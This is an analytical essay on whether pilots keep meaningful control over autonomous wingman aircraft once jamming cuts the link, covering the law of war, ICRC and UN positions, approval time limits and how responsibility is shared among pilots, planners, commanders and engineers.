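Under the law of war, people who plan and carry out attacks must decide on the information reasonably available to them at the time. A pilot who approved a shot on good evidence still answers for the result, but is not at fault merely because the facts changed after the jamming began. A planner who let that approval last 20 minutes near a busy airline route would be harder to excuse.

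### Delegation as ordinary command

On one view, nothing unusual happens when the link drops, because commanders have always given orders to people they could not reach afterward. Penney compares a pilot's control of a CCA to the authority of a flight lead, who directs other pilots without flying their aircraft. She defines "assured control" as confidence that the aircraft will respond appropriately to human command and intent, even when an enemy is disrupting communications. By this definition, control depends on how well the aircraft's behavior matches what the pilot meant, and radio contact is only one way to achieve that.

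CSIS similarly argues that a pilot's delegation to CCAs should extend the commander's intent and let the aircraft use initiative within the mission's limits.

Turkey took a legal version of this position in September 2026, on the last day of UN expert talks on autonomous weapons. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, its representative said the draft text did not rule out autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being" and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control. Turkey's examples were navigation and self-protection. Self-protection is more contentious because it could include a wingman shooting back at an attacker that no human had selected as a target.

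Missiles are the most familiar precedent. A pilot may be unable to call back a missile that guides itself in the last stage of its flight, but few people would say the pilot never had authority over the shot.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, accepts part of this argument. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), it rejects the idea that autonomous weapons make decisions, because the decision to attack "is always made by a human". It also does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it can lock on to a target that someone has already defined. Its proposals for autonomous weapons would therefore not cover the approved shot in the table if the wingman attacks only the aircraft the pilot selected. The ordinary law on attacks would still apply, and the ICRC thinks it requires more than a good order.

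### Control as the power to intervene

Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the attack is likely to cause excessive harm to civilians.

ICRC (2026) argues from this article that the duty continues while the attack is under way, so instructions given beforehand "will not, on their own, constitute sufficient precautions". The ICRC concludes that users of an autonomous weapon must be able to monitor the situation, intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. If the design doesn't allow this, it says, the weapon needs an effective way to destroy or neutralize itself, with a backup that stops it from working as an autonomous weapon once it no longer serves its military purpose.

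The last step matters most for a jammed wingman. The ICRC's position does not require an unbreakable link, and a wingman that locks its missiles when the link fails would arguably meet the demand for self-neutralization without ending its patrol. A 1907 treaty on naval mines set a similar rule, requiring unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them.

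The United States signed Additional Protocol I but never ratified it, so it does not bind US forces. The ICRC also lists the duty to cancel or suspend an attack in its study of customary law, the unwritten rules that can bind states outside a treaty. Some states are wary of being bound this way. Turkey, which is not a party to the protocol either, told the September meeting that accepting the UN text did not mean accepting its rules as settled custom.

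Even where the duty applies, a defender of delegation can object that attackers must do only what is feasible, and a pilot cannot cancel a shot through a jammed receiver. The article also does not specify to whom the problem must become apparent. If only the pilot learns that the target is an airliner, the pilot cannot use the jammed link to alert the wingman, which could still cancel the attack.

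The ICRC replies that choosing the weapon is itself a decision. If a crewed fighter could have done the job and called off the attack in time, the commander may have had to send one instead. In the ICRC's view, using an autonomous weapon does not excuse failing to take a precaution that was feasible with another weapon. This argument is persuasive when planners expect jamming and have an alternative, but weaker when the alternative would expose a crewed jet to a missile battery, because what is feasible also depends on military considerations.

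Current practice partly supports the ICRC's position. According to its 2025 paper, human operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. But these weapons include guns and interceptors that defend ships and vehicles, whose operators may sit close enough to connect by cable. A cable can't connect a pilot to a wingman 70 km ahead.

Anduril, one of the companies building CCAs, also stresses human supervision. Asked how the company would prevent attacks on friendly aircraft, senior vice president Jason Levin said that a human on the loop could make "final decisions on which targets to engage", according to Aerospace America's *Anduril Industries Talks Autonomy, Fury’s History-Making Flight and What Comes Next*. Levin did not explain how this would work without a link, when the person's last decision might be several minutes old.

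### Tight limits as a form of control

A third view is that people can control a machine they can't contact, if they have designed and limited it well enough. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave this idea an influential form in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which sets two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system's behavior responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
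- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in its design or use is in a position to understand what it can do, and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a live link. The southern wingman's patrol can meet the tracking condition if the aircraft stays inside its boundary, detects when it is low on fuel and leaves when the patrol is no longer useful. The patrol meets the tracing condition if the pilot or a planner understood these rules when accepting them.

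Tight limits on target, area and time help with tracking, because fewer things can change during a short task in a small area, but they don't guarantee it. A naval mine has a fixed position and a narrow trigger, yet it can't respond when a war ends. The two conditions are therefore harder to meet than a list of limits.

The latest UN text combines limits with a power to intervene. On September 4, 2026, a group of government experts agreed by consensus on a report containing possible elements of an international instrument, according to EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technology that operate together and are *capable* of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system.

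This test differs from the US one, which exempts a semi-autonomous weapon based on what it is *intended* to do. The chair of the UN talks told delegates, "What matters is what a system is capable of doing." A wingman whose software could choose targets might therefore fall within the UN description even if planners had set it to wait for the pilot. But the chair distinguished between a particular formation that people had identified and a class of targets from which the system chooses. That is close to the US distinction between a selected flight of four and any aircraft of one type.

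EJIL:Talk! also points out that it may be impossible to determine in advance which combination of networked machines counts as the weapon, because one may find the target, another confirm it and a third attack it, and these roles can change during a fight. Jamming makes this harder for a wingman, because losing the link removes other aircraft from the combination partway through the mission.

Paragraph 36 of the draft dealt with control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists its main components as they stood at the start of September:

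| Component of the draft | Could a jammed wingman meet it? |
|---|---|
| Oversight by a responsible chain of command | Yes, for decisions made before the link dropped |
| Limits on target type, time, area, scale and number of engagements | Yes, if planners loaded them |
| Only a human can change the target and mission parameters | Yes, if the software can't rewrite them |
| The ability to deactivate or neutralize the system | Only if an automatic weapons lock counts |

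The right-hand column is an interpretation, and the dispute is over the last row. A wingman without a link can comply if a preset lock counts as neutralizing the weapon, but not if a person must be able to neutralize the weapon at any moment.

A late change of wording to "control and human judgment" bears on the same question. Human Rights Watch wanted "human" attached to both nouns. Greece preferred the earlier wording but told the United Nations meeting that it could accept the new one, because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Without that clarification, a government could argue that software-enforced limits count as the control.

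The draft list shows what many governments were discussing, not rules they had agreed on. Human Rights Watch said in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report did not fully reflect the group's progress. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC had urged governments to keep the detailed measures in paragraph 36. It also wanted to limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. Enemy fighter aircraft are such objects, so even this stricter rule would not by itself stop a wingman from attacking them.

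A binding treaty on autonomous weapons is not close. In November, the 128 states in the UN's conventional weapons convention failed to agree on a specific mandate to negotiate one (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Russia and the United States are among those that oppose new binding rules and argue that existing law is enough, according to ThePrint.

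### How good are the analogies?

A human wingman can notice that the plan no longer fits the situation. Penney writes that an experienced wingman can answer an order with "unable" and a brief reason, or suggest a better course. If the radio fails, the same pilot might still break off an attack after seeing airline markings on the target.

A human wingman also has their own duties under the law of war, so when a flight lead delegates an attack to another pilot, a second person must consider whether it is lawful. The ICRC insists that human commanders and combatants must fulfill these obligations, so delegating the same attack to software does not add a second person to make that judgment.

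Defenders of delegation can reply that planners could give software its own version of "unable" by making it hold fire if the target's identity is uncertain, another aircraft comes too close or its sensors disagree. Human crews do not always handle a loss of contact better. In May 1945, the German submarine U-853 sank an American freighter off Rhode Island a day after German submarines were ordered to stop attacking. Its crew may never have received the order.

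This reply works well for changes that planners can foresee and sensors can detect, but less well when an order gives only an objective. In one set of industry simulations Penney describes, a swarm of autonomous aircraft bunched together on the way to a target so that those on the outside would take the losses and those inside would get through. That might be a clever tactic, but a person would want to know about that trade-off before sending a crewed jet along.

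The missile analogy weakens the longer the aircraft acts without a link. Suppose news that would change the pilot's order arrives at random, on average once every 30 minutes. The chance of missing such news is about 3 percent during a one-minute missile flight, 6 percent during an approval that lasts two minutes and 49 percent during a 20-minute patrol.

The reply is to divide the patrol into tasks with different time limits. A wingman can search for 20 minutes with its missiles disabled, but its permission to fire expires after a minute or two. The patrol is then like an ordinary delegated task and the shot like a missile launch. This seems the best case for letting a jammed wingman fire at all, though it gets weaker the longer the approval lasts.

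Requiring a live link for every shot, by contrast, gives an enemy a reason to jam just before a wingman has a good shot. Supporters of the requirement can answer that jamming would only stop the wingman from firing, and that it could still search, relay messages or protect the route home. Whether that loss of firepower is acceptable depends partly on how many of the formation's missiles the wingmen carry.

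### A ceasefire the wingman cannot hear

Suppose the pilot selects a hostile aircraft at 14:20 and approves one missile, and the approval lasts five minutes. The target is still out of range, so the wingman must wait. The link drops at 14:21. At 14:23 a ceasefire begins, and the pilot hears about it on another radio but cannot tell the wingman. At 14:24 the target comes into range, and the wingman fires because the approval is still valid. A two-minute approval would have expired at 14:22.

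The wingman was tracking the right aircraft, had identified it correctly and kept to every limit the pilot had set. The shot was wrong because of an agreement between governments, which better sensors would not have detected. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the wingman failed to track a relevant reason.

Other reasons for canceling a shot raise different problems. The table shows how Article 57(2)(b) might apply to each for a state that has joined the protocol.

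| What the pilot learns | Must the attacker cancel? | Could the wingman find out by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| The target is an airliner | Yes | Perhaps, from its transponder, route or shape |
| The target is a friendly jet | Cancellation is plainly necessary, but the article is meant to protect civilians | Perhaps, if the jet's identification equipment works |
| A ceasefire has begun | Probably, because the attack may no longer offer a military advantage | No, unless a broadcast reaches it |
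| The commander wants to follow the target to its base | No, this is a matter of tactics | No |

The ceasefire is a less obvious case under the article because an enemy fighter is normally a military objective. But under the ICRC's reading, even such an object is a lawful target only while destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Firing after a ceasefire would also break the agreement and might restart the fighting.

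The pilot has about a minute to act, and could try a relay or a satellite, ask another controller to send the cancellation, or warn the target's crew on an emergency frequency. As a last resort, the pilot could shoot down the wingman, as the US Air Force did with its own Reaper over Afghanistan in 2009, but a missile fired from 70 km away might arrive too late.

People who regard the approval as an ordinary command could fairly say that the pilot gave a lawful order and did everything possible afterward. That doesn't settle whether anyone should have let the approval last five minutes, especially if ceasefire talks were already in the news. The ICRC expects users of autonomous weapons to account for "reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes in circumstances", and the same precaution makes sense for a shot that nobody can call off.

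A two-minute limit on the approval would have prevented the attack, because the approval would have expired at 14:22. A rule that locks the missiles 10 seconds after the last heartbeat would also have prevented it. If the sides had announced the ceasefire in advance, planners could have loaded 14:23 as a time after which no wingman may fire. For a sudden ceasefire, the force could broadcast a short, authenticated cancel code over every available path. A receiver can listen longer for each part of a short message, so the code might get through jamming that blocks radar tracks and detailed orders. None of these measures covers every case. If the ceasefire had begun at 14:21:05 and the target had come into range two seconds later, the wingman could still have fired under either the two-minute limit or the 10-second lock.

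### Who delegated?

The pilot may have made only one of the decisions that gave the wingman its authority. In the five-minute example, the pilot chose the target, but somebody else probably decided how long an approval lasts, whether it remains valid after the link is lost, and how many seconds of silence count as a lost link.

The mission planner may have chosen the patrol area, the alternate task and how long the approval lasts. CSIS notes that most flight planning happens in command centers, where staff match aircraft to targets and a senior commander approves the target list. The F-22 pilot might receive a finished plan that already includes the lost-link settings.

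The commander who sets the rules of engagement decides whether a wingman may fire at all without a link. That decision is probably the most important delegation of authority, and it may apply to hundreds of flights whose pilots the commander never meets.

Engineers choose the default timeout, which can determine whether a wingman is still allowed to fire when the target comes into range. The defaults in the open-source and commercial drone manuals described earlier range from five seconds to a minute. If a planner never changes the default, an engineer who knew nothing about the mission has in effect chosen the timeout for it.

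The law of war directs some of its precautions at "those who plan or decide upon an attack", a phrase the ICRC quotes. That clearly can include planners and commanders as well as pilots, but it fits engineers less well, because they usually work on the software long before anyone plans a particular attack. An engineer can therefore set a default that affects an attack without being one of the people who must judge whether the attack is lawful.

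If an air battle manager hands the wingman to the F-22 pilot in flight, the pilot takes over an aircraft with settings that other people chose and the pilot may never have seen. The pilot has authority over the wingman while the link works, but it would be misleading to say that this pilot delegated authority for what the wingman does after the link is lost.

When four groups share responsibility, it may turn out that none of them is responsible. The pilot relied on the plan, the planner on the default, the engineer on the commander's rules and the commander on the pilot's judgment. Each might have acted reasonably, but the tracing condition requires at least one of them to have understood how the parts would work together.

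### Making the delegation explicit

The simplest remedy is for the pilot to review the lost-link settings before flight and formally accept them. The review would have to be short, because a pilot with four wingmen and 15 settings for each would face 60 items and might approve them without reading them. The planning software could show only the weapon settings and anything that differs from the squadron's standard comm-out contract. A pilot who takes custody in flight should see the same summary before accepting.

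Permission to fire needs a separate expiry time from the patrol's, which the earlier comparison can help set. With its invented values, a shot is worth taking only if it is at least 97.1 percent likely to be right. Suppose the shot is 99 percent likely to be right when the pilot approves it, and news that would make it wrong arrives on average once every 30 minutes. After *t* minutes, the chance that the shot is right is 0.99 × e^(−*t*/30), which falls to 97.1 percent in about 35 seconds. If such news arrives on average once every two hours, the approval can last about 2 minutes 20 seconds.

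Nobody will know these rates precisely, but the calculation shows why one expiry time would not suit every mission. Approvals should expire sooner near airline routes, during ceasefire talks or when friendly jets are about to cross the area. The pilot should also see the time remaining, because a pilot who wrongly thinks an approval has expired might fly into the wingman's line of fire.

The force could record each setting's value, who chose it and when, who accepted it, and whether it was a default. According to the ICRC, the July 2026 UN draft would have required autonomous weapons to be traceable and explainable. Such a record would help with both. A copy should stay on the ground, since the wingman may not come back.

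These measures would help establish who gave the authority and who is accountable for its use, but they would not let the pilot change an order after the link drops. A pilot who doesn't accept that has to refuse the setting before takeoff or decline to approve the shot.
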